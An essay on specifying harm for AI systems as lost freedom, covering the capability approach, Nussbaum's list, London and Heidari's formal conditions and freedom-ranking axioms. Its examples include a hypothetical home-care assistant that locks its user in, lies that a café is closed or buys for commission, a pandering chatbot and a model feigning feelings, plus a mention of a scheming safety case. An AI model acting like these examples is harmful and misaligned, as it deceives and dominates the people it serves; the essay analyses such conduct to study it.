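# Measuring harm as lost freedom: capabilities, option sets and empowerment as specifications of harm for AI systems

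## What does it mean to measure harm as lost freedom?

To measure harm as lost freedom is to judge an event by what it leaves a person able to do and to be. On this view, an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone when it takes away alternatives the person could have chosen, even if it causes no pain and thwarts no wish. Three bodies of work offer ways to make the idea exact. The capability approach, founded by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on people's real freedoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that a person has such a freedom only with all the means needed to use it. Social choice theory, a branch of economics, has rules for comparing how much freedom two sets of alternatives offer. Reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, has a quantity called empowerment, which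 measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that AI safety researchers nearly always describe their field as the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. That goal is only as clear as the word "harm". A human carer can manage without a definition because most people recognise harm when they see it, but an AI system works from what its developers wrote down or rewarded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that a slightly wrong specification can give unacceptable results if the system follows it to the letter, even with a single user whose preferences are fixed and well defined. One of its examples is a chatbot that learns to pander because its developers trained it to say things users approve of.

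A *harm specification* is a definition of harm precise enough to guide, constrain or evaluate what an AI system does. Developers do not always have one. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no definition of "severe harm" in the safety case and had to adopt its own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This definition suits catastrophes but gives no guidance on an assistant that slowly reduces one person's options.

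### Four ideas of what harm is

An older man lives alone with a home-care assistant, an AI system that controls his front door, orders his shopping and places his calls. He can spend an evening in four ways: walk to the café and play cards, cook dinner, phone his daughter, or stay in his chair and read. The assistant could prevent any of these except reading. One winter evening it locks the door at six because he has fallen on ice before. He had planned to read anyway, and he goes to bed content without ever trying the door. Has the assistant harmed him?

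If harm means lower welfare, the assistant has not harmed the man, because his evening went exactly as well as it would have with the door open. Nor has it harmed him if harm means a frustrated preference, because he wanted to read and he did. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a chapter on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, distinguishes these definitions by pointing out that a utilitarian need not treat every unfulfilled desire as a harm, and can reserve the word for conduct that causes more pain than pleasure. Both definitions have strengths. A welfare measure, for example, directly records the benefit if the lock prevents a broken hip. But the preference view has a weakness that matters a good deal for AI, because the assistant can change the preferences themselves. If it talks the man out of playing cards until he no longer wants to go, it has not frustrated any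 preference.

A third view takes harm to be the violation of a right. Mill held that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and later defenders of this "harm principle" had to define harm. Joel Feinberg took it to be a setback to a person's interests, and thought it could justify coercion only if the setback was also wrongful, which losing a tennis match is not. Joseph Raz argued that one can harm people by denying them what they are due, even if they end up no worse off than before. Few would deny that the man is due an unlocked door, but it is less clear whether he is due fresh vegetables or a call to his daughter at eleven at night. Tahzib concludes in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that, on Raz's account, a prior theory of what people are due determines what counts as harm, and the word "harm" adds almost nothing to that theory. A developer who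 specifies harm as the violation of rights therefore still has to specify which rights people have.

On the fourth view, the assistant has harmed the man because he had four possible evenings and now has three. This view also has some basis in legal philosophy. Raz wrote that depriving a person of opportunities is a way of causing harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes and endorses the remark. But Raz holds that people should have an *adequate* range of *valuable* options, and deciding what is adequate or valuable requires a moral theory. Merely counting options requires much less theory, and is correspondingly less believable as an account of what matters.

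### Why look at options at all?

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) gives an example much like the locked door. Jill, a new graduate, has just chosen teaching as her life's work. An ordinary evaluation would look at the salary, the benefits and the kind of life that teaching brings. Suppose, though, that her society had earlier ruled out most other occupations as unsuitable for women, including civil engineering, which she preferred. Foster thinks this should change how we judge the outcome, and that it may do so even if she would still have become a teacher given a free choice.

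The last step separates the definitions. If Jill wanted to be an engineer, the ban also harms her on a preference view, because she got her second choice. If teaching was her first choice all along, the ban doesn't change her job, pay or satisfaction, and she loses only the option of careers she would not have taken.

Foster reports two answers to why those should count. One is that having more options is valuable in itself, whatever the options are like. The other is that Jill may be undecided and might come to prefer engineering, so keeping that career open is valuable to her now. The second answer seems stronger, because it rests on the fact that people change their minds. But if Jill's preference were fixed and known for certain, only the first answer would give a reason to object to the ban.

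Measuring options also has a practical advantage, because one can describe a person's options without knowing what the person wants. Bengio and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to define a user's true goals when preferences are malleable, constructed or incomplete. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid the problem by designing a system that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals and considers a wide range of possible ones. The system still needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and a model of how the world would respond. These models require a lot of knowledge, but much of it is about physical things such as doors and pavements, and is easier to check than knowledge about desires.

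The remaining reason is that a measure of options leaves the choice to the person. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) formalize the capability approach for AI and apply its criteria to the options people have before they choose, not the life they then choose. Someone who works long hours out of love for the job has lost nothing by this standard, while someone who works the same hours with no real chance to rest falls below an acceptable minimum. Likewise, the man who reads every night of the year has lost nothing if he could have gone out.

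### Opportunity and process

Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The *opportunity* aspect concerns what a person can achieve, and the *process* aspect concerns who decides and how. Option sets describe only the opportunity aspect. Foster's three variants of Jill's case show how the two aspects can differ. In the first, society removes careers from her list. In the second, a village chieftain presses her to adopt his preferences. In the third, a government functionary makes the choice for her.

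A measure of Jill's options detects the missing careers. It detects the functionary only if options are defined as things Jill herself could choose, a requirement that a careless definition may omit. It misses the chieftain, because every career is still open to her. In the same way, the home-care assistant could leave the door unlocked but mention every afternoon that the pavements are icy and that his friends at the café seemed tired last time. He would still have four evenings open to him but would spend all of them in the chair.

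Raz gives the example of a willing slave who does worthwhile things and would choose to do exactly the same things without an order. He denies that such a person is autonomous, however good the options, because someone else is in command, and adding more options does not change that.

Some measures start from the process side instead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is different from measuring lost options, although the vocabulary is similar. On this definition, a prisoner with very few options can be empowered, and a person can be disempowered without losing any ability. The man whose assistant discourages him from going out may therefore score badly on this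 measure and perfectly on a measure of lost options.

### Four choices behind any such measure

Specifying harm as lost options requires deciding what counts as an option, how to add options up, what to compare the result with, and whose options to include.

Unlocking the door doesn't help a man who can't climb the hill to the café. London and Heidari therefore count the ways of living that people could actually achieve, given their resources, their bodies and skills, and the society around them. Heitzig and Potham count possible goals, where a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. Both approaches require someone to decide how finely to divide the possibilities. "Going out" and "staying in" are two options. Counting four possible evenings separately gives four, and counting each opponent at cards separately may give dozens. The amount the man loses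 when the door is locked depends on this decision.

The options must then be added up. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives the example of a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a bus line, and so needs some measure of how much capability each would add. In a simple count of the man's options, the locked door and the dead telephone are equal losses because each removes one of his four possible evenings, but he may well not see them as equal. Giving the call to his daughter more weight would fix this, but the obvious source for that weight is what he wants, which the approach was meant to do without knowing.

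Whether something counts as a loss also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that before the assistant arrived the man could not manage his stiff front door at all. Compared with yesterday, he has lost an evening out because of the lock at six. Compared with a life without the assistant, the comparison used in counterfactual definitions of harm, he has lost nothing, and in daytime he has gained. Compared with what he is due, he may have a complaint in either case. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes ways to test whether AI agents preserve their users' agency, requires such a baseline because the question is whether help changed the user's future ability to decide and act, not just whether it helped at the time.

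Finally, other people besides the man are affected. His card partners lose a fourth player. His daughter, who no longer has to worry about ice, may be free to go away for the weekend. London and Heidari extend their model to people who never use the system, such as an older adult whose children install a surveillance device in her home, or a job-seeker whose application a screening program filters out. Once several people count, one person can gain freedom while another loses it, and the specification has to include a rule for such cases.

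### Constraint, objective and evaluation

How much precision a measure needs depends on its use. A measure used as a *constraint* rules out certain actions while the system pursues some other task. London and Heidari propose the constraint that an interaction must not leave a person without any way of living that meets the minimum level of every basic capability. They offer their model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and do not intend developers to automate compliance with the constraint. Heitzig and Potham mention a stricter constraint, under which people's long-term power must never fall, and add that it may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if the man's budget no longer covers both the telephone and the groceries, he loses something whatever the assistant does.

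When the measure is used as an *objective*, the system tries to increase it. Heitzig and Potham use their measure this way, but their system maximises only softly, favouring actions with higher scores without always taking the highest. They argue that any such metric will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and that a system that pushes the score to its limit may push those aspects to bad values.

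People can use the measure as an *evaluation*, judging what the system did without building the measure into it. This use has the most practical experience behind it, although existing tests score an assistant's conduct rather than counting anyone's options. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how far assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that the models it tested scored relatively low on user agency. The pass rate was zero on one criterion, intrusion into the user's own planning, and because that result was so uniform, the paper recommends auditing the scoring rules before blaming the models alone. Sharma and colleagues applied their measure to 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The most common severe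 problem, a serious potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average, which is a fairly strong reason not to use approval as a substitute for a measure of harm.

The effect of a mistake in the measure depends on how the measure is used. A flawed evaluation produces a misleading score, which somebody may notice and correct. A flawed constraint blocks the wrong actions, so the assistant refuses to lock the door even when a stranger is trying to get in. A flawed objective leads the system to search for actions that the measure rates too highly. For example, an assistant that earned credit for every option it offered could phone the man separately about dozens of ways to spend his evening.

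## What counts as harm on the capability approach?

On the capability approach, a loss of freedom harms people most gravely when it leaves them below a minimum everyone is entitled to. Sen and Nussbaum wanted to know what to compare when judging whether people are equal or whether a society is just, and did not set out to define harm. London and Heidari later turned Sen's and Nussbaum's answers into conditions on what an AI system may do to a person.

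### Neither resources nor satisfaction

Sen first set out the idea in a lecture at Stanford, *Equality of What?* (1979). His main example is a disabled man who gets half as much utility (pleasure, or satisfied desire) from any given income as a second man, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian maximising total utility will give the pleasure-wizard more money, because he gets more utility from it. The disabled man then has a lower income as well as getting less utility from any given income.

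Equalising people's total satisfaction would help the disabled man, but only while he is unhappy. Sen then supposes that the man has a cheerful temperament, low expectations, or a religious faith that promises a reward after death. He is now as satisfied as anybody else, so he loses his claim to extra help, although he still cannot get about.

John Rawls proposed comparing something more objective, namely "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, which he presumed any rational person wants. The disabled man has no claim on this measure either, because he has the same goods as everyone else. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this, because Rawls treated goods as the advantage itself, when advantage lies in what goods do for a particular person. The difference would hardly matter if people were much alike, but their health, body size, climate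 and working conditions vary.

Sen concluded that both measures leave out "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community. He considered equality of basic capabilities a guide to only one part of morality, and he thought any weighting of one capability against another would depend on the culture.

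Like a measure of welfare, a measure of resources does not capture the locked door, because after six the older man still has the same pension and furniture, and a full refrigerator.

Standard economics also gives this result. In a later lecture, *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen considers the "budget set", meaning everything a consumer can afford. On the standard theory, the consumer is no worse off if the set shrinks but still contains their favourite bundle, even if every other bundle disappears. Sen objects that this confuses how much freedom a person has with how much that freedom contributes to their well-being. One may decide that the lost bundles did not matter, but an unchanged choice does not show that the consumer has lost no freedom. The objection seems right, but it is not enough for a harm specification, because it shows that the man's loss is real and leaves open whether the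 loss harms him.

### Conversion factors, and why fasting is not starving

What a person can do with a resource depends on conversion factors. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives four sources of variation. People differ in body and mind, for instance through disability or proneness to illness. They differ in the resources around them that they do not own, such as public health care or helpful neighbours. They also differ in their physical environments and in their position relative to others. Adam Smith illustrated the last of these when he observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what other people wear, so the same social standing can cost more in a rich country.

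Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, illustrate the point with a bicycle, which greatly extends what its owner can do in the Netherlands, where there are paths for it, but may add nothing in a desert. Conversion factors also matter for harm, because they make the same act harmful to one person and trivial to another. If an assistant's telephone service fails for a week, a man who can walk to his daughter's house is merely inconvenienced, while a man who cannot leave his chair may lose all contact with his daughter.

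The capability approach also distinguishes functionings from capabilities. Sen points out that Mahatma Gandhi, when he fasted in protest against British rule in India, was no better nourished than a famine victim, so the two look the same on a measure of functionings. Their capabilities differ because Gandhi could have eaten. Under a harm specification built on capabilities, an assistant that accepts its user's decision to skip dinner therefore does no harm, while one that lets the food run out does.

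This is a "positive" notion of freedom, concerned with what people can achieve, whereas "negative" freedom is the absence of interference by others. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen describes a person who is hungry because wages are low, although nobody has stopped this person from looking for better work. The person lacks positive freedom even though their negative freedom is intact. The distinction matters for harm because the older man's capability set is the same whether an icy hill or a locked door keeps him from the café. Sen allows that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may be especially objectionable, beyond the freedom lost, but comparing capability sets does not capture that extra objection.

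Comparing capabilities leaves out some moral considerations. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men. Sen notes that if only equality in the capability to live long mattered, one could argue for giving women less medical attention than men with the same illness. He thinks this would plainly be unfair, and concludes that capabilities can be only one part of a theory of justice.

### Nussbaum's list

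A definition of harm also has to specify which capabilities count. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and derives ten capabilities that such a life requires:

1. *Life*: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. *Bodily health*: good health, adequate food and shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity*: moving freely from place to place, safety from assault, and choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
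4. *Senses, imagination and thought*: using one's mind with the help of an adequate education, and with freedom of expression and religion.
5. *Emotions*: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear or anxiety stunting one's emotional life.
6. *Practical reason*: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's life.
7. *Affiliation*: living with others and caring about them, and having the social bases of self-respect, free from humiliation and discrimination.
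8. *Other species*: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. *Play*: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment*: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

A society that fails to guarantee each of these to every citizen, up to some threshold, is not fully just, however rich it is. It cannot make up for neglecting one by providing more of another. People are owed the capability, but they may decline to use it. Nussbaum's example is the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics and would feel violated by compulsory voting, yet support the right to vote.

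The list makes it possible to grade losses independently of how much people mind them. Nussbaum compares a motorcyclist who must wear a helmet with a citizen who loses the vote. The motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay very little to keep the vote, but she holds that only the loss of the vote violates basic justice. An AI developer who measured harm by complaints, or by what users would pay to undo a change, would rank the helmet rule as the greater harm.

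The threshold is the weak point. Ratti and Graves, who adopt Nussbaum's list, concede that it is not clear where the threshold lies. Nussbaum deliberately words the items abstractly so that citizens, legislatures and courts in different countries can fill them in differently. That is reasonable in a theory of constitutions, but it means that a developer who copies the ten headings does not yet have a harm specification.

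### Does there have to be a list?

Sen has always declined to draw up a definitive list of capabilities, and Nussbaum argues that he needs one. She says freedom as such is too vague a goal because freedoms conflict. A landowner's freedom to keep land limits what land reform can do for the poor, and a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. She also argues that some freedoms are bad in themselves. She reports that when she put this to Sen at a discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, he answered that freedom is always good but people can misuse it, as men can use their strength to beat women. She found this unpersuasive because some freedoms, such as the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty, contain an injustice in their description.

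Her point matters for harm specifications. An assistant that refuses to help a man track his former wife's movements reduces his options, so a definition that protected every option equally would count the refusal as harming him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers would still use "capability" neutrally, for bad abilities as well as good ones, partly because researchers studying domestic violence need to record what husbands are able to do. But these philosophers accept that a particular theory will usually need a further rule for selecting the capabilities that matter.

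Sen accepts lists of capabilities in general, and helped to design the United Nations' Human Development Index around a very short one. He objects only to a single list, fixed for ever by theorists without public discussion. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it zero weight in every assessment, whatever the assessment is for. The capabilities that matter also change with social conditions. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but access to the web has since become important too. Public argument can also reveal overlooked capabilities, such as freedom from fixed family roles, which feminist economists brought to attention.

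Sen thinks a fixed ranking would be no better than a fixed list. If nourishment always came before shelter, the smallest improvement in diet would outweigh any improvement in shelter, however large.

For AI, Sen's and Nussbaum's positions may be closer than their dispute suggests. Nussbaum calls her own list open-ended and has revised it, and developers need some list to use a harm specification at all. The two still disagree about who may leave things out. On Sen's view, the list should suit the purpose, so a home-care assistant and a recruitment program would have different ones. But the company selling the product also describes its purpose, and has a reason to omit whatever the product damages. A common minimum like Nussbaum's guards against this, and so does the public discussion Sen calls for, but only if it takes place.

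### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari build these ideas into a formal model, extending notation that Sen had used. It describes one person at the time of an interaction with an AI system, and has three ingredients:

- x, the person's resources: money, housing, possessions, and also information. X is the set of all the bundles of resources within the person's reach, for example by exchanging money for goods or by visiting a library.
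- c, the person's characteristics, such as strong legs, eyesight, or the ability to read English.
- s, the social conditions: roads, libraries, and norms about who may go where.

A person combines these through a "pattern of use", f, which is a way of turning resources into a life. The result is a functioning vector b, a list of everything the person then does and is:

b = f(x; s, c)

Suppose an older woman goes to the library and reads the books she likes. Reading is then one entry in her b. To achieve it, she needs the fare, the eyesight, the ability to read, a library within reach, and a society that does not bar her from using it. At the moment of choice she can vary x and f but not c or s, although over the years she might learn a language or campaign for a bus route.

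The freedom set Q collects every functioning vector the person could reach:

Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some available f and some x in X }

Q is the capability set in mathematical form. It contains excellent lives and miserable ones alike, so London and Heidari add a threshold vector θ with one minimum for each basic capability. If they use Nussbaum's list, θ has ten entries. A function r rates each life b on the same ten scales, and Q∗ keeps only the lives that reach the minimum on all of them:

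Q∗ = { b in Q : r(b) is at least θ in every entry }

A life must meet every threshold to be in Q∗, which is a stricter test than checking whether each threshold can be met separately. Suppose the older man can afford enough food if he gives up the telephone, and can afford the telephone if he goes short of food. He can meet either threshold, but no life open to him meets both, so Q∗ is empty.

London and Heidari let the minimum depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of, for example, control over the environment. Otherwise the minimum is the same for everyone, whatever their society or wealth. Smith's point about clothes still enters through s, since the coat that secures the same minimum of self-respect can cost more in one country than in another.

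However, the threshold θ depends on c, and an interaction can change c. If we applied the model literally, we would judge a severely disabling injury against the lower threshold that applies after it. The obvious fix is to keep the threshold that applied before the injury.

### The first condition: some decent life must remain

By an "interaction" London and Heidari mean anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. This restores the difference between the lock and the ice, since ice that nobody put there is not an interaction. Their first necessary condition is short:

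*If Q∗ contains at least one life before the interaction, it must contain at least one afterwards.*

If Q∗ was already empty, the least that others owe the person is not to push any basic capability down further.

The condition does not require Q∗ to keep its size, for two reasons. First, Q∗ represents a social minimum, not how well someone's life is going, so it may be acceptable for a person to give up the option of some decent lives in exchange for a benefit. An older man does this if he moves in with his daughter and can no longer live exactly as he likes. A rule against any shrinkage would prohibit most promises. Second, the condition is only necessary, so an interaction can satisfy it and still be wrong on other grounds.

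Whether locking the door meets the condition depends on the threshold for bodily integrity, which on Nussbaum's list includes moving freely from place to place. The man can go out all day, phone his daughter in the evening and eat well. If daytime movement is enough, Q∗ still contains many lives and the assistant has met the condition. If being unable to leave one's own house after six falls below the minimum, every life still open to him does too, Q∗ is empty, and the assistant has committed what London and Heidari call a serious moral wrong. The second reading is easier to defend, since confinement is a standard example of what a right to free movement forbids. But the formula does not specify which reading to use, so two developers using the same list could program opposite answers.

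### The second condition: the lives a person values

A person could lose almost every worthwhile alternative and still have one decent life left. The second condition is meant to prevent this. It brings in the person's own values through a function v, which rates each life on every goal the person has on reflection. London and Heidari keep v apart from passing preferences, such as a wish for a wooden pencil over a mechanical one. They also leave the ratings as separate numbers. One life counts as better than another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for one. The lives that nothing else in Q beats in this sense are the person's "maximal life plans", M. The condition is:

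*For every life in M, the person must still be able to reach some life that is at least as good for every goal.*

To see how it works, suppose the older man has two goals, company and quiet, and rates his four evenings on each. (Evenings stand in for whole lives, and the numbers are only illustrative.)

| Evening | Company | Quiet | Is it in M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards at the café | 3 | 0 | Yes |
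| Phoning his daughter | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Cooking dinner | 1 | 1 | No, the phone call beats it |
| Reading | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Locking the door takes away his option of going to the café. None of his remaining options gives him as much company, so the assistant has broken the second condition, even on a night when he meant to read. Taking over the cooking would not break that condition, because cooking was not in M. It would not break the first condition either if he still gets his meals.

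If we merge the two columns into one score and count quiet double, the café scores 3, the phone call 4, dinner 3 and reading 6. Reading alone is now in M and is still available after the lock, so the condition is satisfied. Nothing about the man or his evenings has changed, but the violation has disappeared because adding the scores lets a surplus of quiet make up for a loss of company. London and Heidari keep the ratings separate partly because they do not want to assume that every part of a life can be traded against every other.

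The example also exposes a limit that London and Heidari do not discuss. With a single score, the second condition requires an interaction to leave the person an option at least as good as their best one before. This is the standard economic test that Sen criticised in 1987. Using separate goals softens the test but does not replace it. If the man had no interest in company, even on reflection, the lock would pass, and only the threshold for bodily integrity could still count against it. In Foster's example, Jill is a new graduate whose society had closed most careers to women. If teaching was better than engineering for every goal she had, the restriction would also pass the second condition. She might come to want engineering later, but London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes of mind to future work. Their first condition does rest on an interest in being able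 to revise one's plans, but it protects that interest only up to the minimum level.

To apply the first condition, a developer needs to know the person's circumstances and decide on thresholds. To apply the second, the developer also needs to know what the person values on reflection, and London and Heidari, in discussing interference for someone's own good, expect outsiders to get this wrong often. The second condition therefore removes one advantage of measuring options, which was that developers could avoid guessing what people want.

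### Wrongs that a single number would merge

Suppose that, by some measure, the older man has lost one evening out of four. He may have lost it in several ways, some more wrong than others, and they can't all be remedied in the same way. London and Heidari use the model to distinguish them.

In *coercion*, someone uses force, or threatens to make the person's freedom set worse, without any right to do so. The assistant might threaten to stop ordering groceries if he goes to the café. The walk is still possible, but he can no longer have both the walk and his groceries. Ransomware is coercive in this way, and a recruitment platform might be too if it has become the only route to jobs in some trade and demands private data in return for access.

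In *deception*, someone steers another person's choice by controlling information. If the assistant falsely tells the man that the café has closed for the winter, he can still physically go there, so counting only what is physically possible would show no loss. The model can count a loss here because it treats information as a resource. Deception can also concern a person's own abilities, as when the man is falsely told that he can no longer manage the hill, or the value of an option. One of London and Heidari's examples from actual systems is a language model that encourages users to think it has feelings, so that they confide in it or follow advice that goes against their interests.

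*Exploitation* is harder to fit into this account. Here someone steers a person towards whatever brings a material advantage to somebody else, as when the assistant buys the man's shopping from the store that pays its maker the highest commission. This often involves coercion or deception, but an exploitative offer can also add an option, which the person may accept freely and with full information. No measure of lost options would detect that. London and Heidari nevertheless bring exploitation under their first condition by arguing that the minimum of affiliation includes being treated as a moral equal, and so includes fair terms. Nussbaum's definition of affiliation allows this. But once fairness is part of a threshold, we identify the wrong with a theory of fairness and only record it in the set Q∗. Tahzib made a similar complaint about Raz's account of harm.

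*Domination* is the broadest of the four. The dominating party has enough power over a person's information or circumstances that the person ends up choosing whatever that party wants, regardless of the person's own values. The motive need not be money. For example, whoever decides what a social media platform shows its users could use that power to promote a political movement. London and Heidari regard exploitation and unjustified paternalism as kinds of domination. Of these, unjustified paternalism best describes the locked door, because the assistant acts for the man's own good.

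### Who would apply the list?

The formulas look ready to program, but London and Heidari expect serious difficulties, ethical as well as technical, in any attempt to automate compliance.

One objection to automating the list is that a system would have to recognise humiliation, justified anger and adequate education, and rate each on a scale, before it could compute whether Q∗ is empty. Today's language models can discuss these terms fluently, which weakens the simplest form of the objection. A harder problem is that Nussbaum left the items abstract so that democratic institutions could decide what they require. A system that decides this itself takes over their role, however well it understands the terms. Measures that count reachable states of the world avoid this problem only by ignoring the distinctions the list was meant to draw.

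Recent work on AI ethics mostly treats the capability approach as a tool for people to use. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) uses it to show that one moral framework can serve quite different kinds of inquiry. One kind compares the purposes and outputs of AI systems with society's existing commitments, without examining how the systems work internally. Ratti's example is a 2019 United Nations roadmap that applies existing development goals and human rights to AI. Another kind changes the data, the training procedure or the model so that the systems reflect a given commitment.

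Ratti and Graves combine both in a proposal for auditing medical AI. They ask which conversion factors users need in order to benefit from a tool and how its designers have dealt with them. Their main case is a widely used health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used spending on health care as a stand-in for need. Spending tracks need only among people who can get care, which takes insurance, a stable income or a clinic nearby. The designers had in effect assumed that everybody had these. The baseline determines whether the patients whom the algorithm passed over lost anything or merely failed to gain.

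The audit has four steps. The developers document how they built the tool. Software then flags passages in the documents that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists examine these passages, then discuss possible changes with the developers. Ratti and Graves imagine a program that selects patients with diabetes for home-delivered meals. An auditor might notice that the designers assumed every patient has a freezer and a microwave oven, which is untrue of people without secure housing. Similarly, gaps in a patient's test results may mean that the patient ignores medical advice, has no transport to the clinic, or checks blood sugar carefully at home without reporting it. A model that treats all gaps alike will be wrong about some of these patients.

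The proposal uses an invented example, so it provides no evidence yet that such audits prevent harm. It also covers only one capability, health, although Nussbaum does not allow one capability to compensate for another. Its strength is that it identifies the people a tool will fail before anyone has to quantify their freedom. Thresholds are still hard to justify, however. Ratti and Graves suggest that guaranteeing everyone one nutritious meal a day would make the program's costs and benefits easier to balance, but they do not explain why it should be one meal rather than two.

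## Can the freedom in a set of options be measured?

London and Heidari's conditions test whether a person still has enough freedom without measuring how much they have lost, so they cannot be used to decide whether an assistant does more damage by locking the front door or by cutting off the telephone. To make such comparisons, social choice theorists look for a *freedom ranking*, a rule for deciding which of two option sets offers more freedom. They usually state a few axioms that any sensible ranking should satisfy, then prove which rankings satisfy all of them.

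Measures of freedom normally start from a finite list of options, from which the person can get any one, but only one, just by choosing it. Such a list doesn't show why an option is missing. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, compare a man who cannot become a footballer because the state bars black players with a man who cannot become one because of a physical handicap. The same career is missing from both option sets, though the man barred by the state has arguably lost more freedom. The list also doesn't show how far people depend on one another. The older man can choose to walk to the café, but he can play cards there only if his partners turn up.

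### Three axioms that leave only counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

1. *Equality without choice*: any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom. {x} and {y} are equal, whatever x and y are.
2. *Gain from choice*: {x, y} offers more freedom than {x}.
3. *Independence*: if z is in neither A nor B, then A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A with z added offers at least as much as B with z added.

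They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

Each axiom is easy to accept. A person with one option has no choice at all, whatever the option is, and a person with two has some. If the same new option becomes available in two situations, that seems no reason to change one's mind about which was freer. But only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it is the cardinality rule, which compares sets by the number of options in them:

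A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

To see why, suppose one man can spend the evening playing cards or phoning his daughter, and another can cook or read. By equality without choice, having only cards gives as much freedom as having only cooking. By independence, this stays true when the phone call is added to both, so {cards, phone} gives as much freedom as {cooking, phone}. Having only the phone call also gives as much freedom as having only reading, so adding cooking to both shows that {cooking, phone} gives as much freedom as {cooking, reading}. The two men are therefore equally free.

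The same swapping works for sets of any size. Suppose all sets of n options tie, and let A and B be two sets with n + 1 options each. If they share an option, we can remove it from both. The remaining sets tie by assumption, and independence lets us put the option back without breaking the tie. If they share nothing, we can replace one option in B with one from A. The new set shares an option with both A and B, so it ties with each, and A therefore ties with B. For sets of different sizes, we start with {x, y}, which beats {x} by gain from choice. Adding the same further options to both keeps the larger set ahead.

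Pattanaik and Xu, who proved the theorem, described counting as a "naive principle". Barberà and colleagues, who include Pattanaik, report that many people have found it too naive, including Pattanaik and Xu. The result is better read as a warning that anyone who dislikes counting has to reject at least one axiom that looked harmless.

Foster weakened the axioms to find which one leads to counting. If we require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, just one other ranking becomes possible, a trivial one on which all sets are equally free. If independence also works in one direction only, so that adding the same option to two sets preserves their order but removing it may not, we can also count up to some limit and stop. With a limit of three, for example, a fourth possible evening adds nothing. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, so Foster concludes that equality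 without choice is the key axiom. It amounts to assuming that we cannot tell one option from another, which leaves little except the number of options to rank sets by.

Counting also fails when options vary continuously. A man who can set his thermostat anywhere from 10 to 25 degrees has infinitely many options, and he still does if the assistant restricts him to between 18 and 19. Pattanaik and Xu later extended their approach to infinite sets, where one acceptable ranking compares volumes. For the thermostat, the volume is the length of the range, which falls from 15 degrees to 1. This is sensible for temperatures, but volume is hard to define for options such as making a phone call.

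### A train, a blue car and a red car

Equality without choice implies that a traveller who can reach a town only by train is as free as one who can reach it only by driving a blue car. If a red car also becomes available to each of them, independence implies that a choice between the train and the red car offers exactly as much freedom as a choice between the blue car and the red car. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) uses this example to show what is wrong with many freedom rankings. It also cites Thomas Aquinas's remark that although an angel is worth more than a stone, two angels are not therefore worth more than an angel and a stone.

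In this example one can keep the axiom of equality without choice and reject independence, because the red car's contribution depends on what the traveller already has. It adds a lot of freedom if the traveller has a train and very little if they have a blue car. An assistant that followed the cardinality rule could cancel its user's rail pass, offer a second colour of car and record no loss of freedom.

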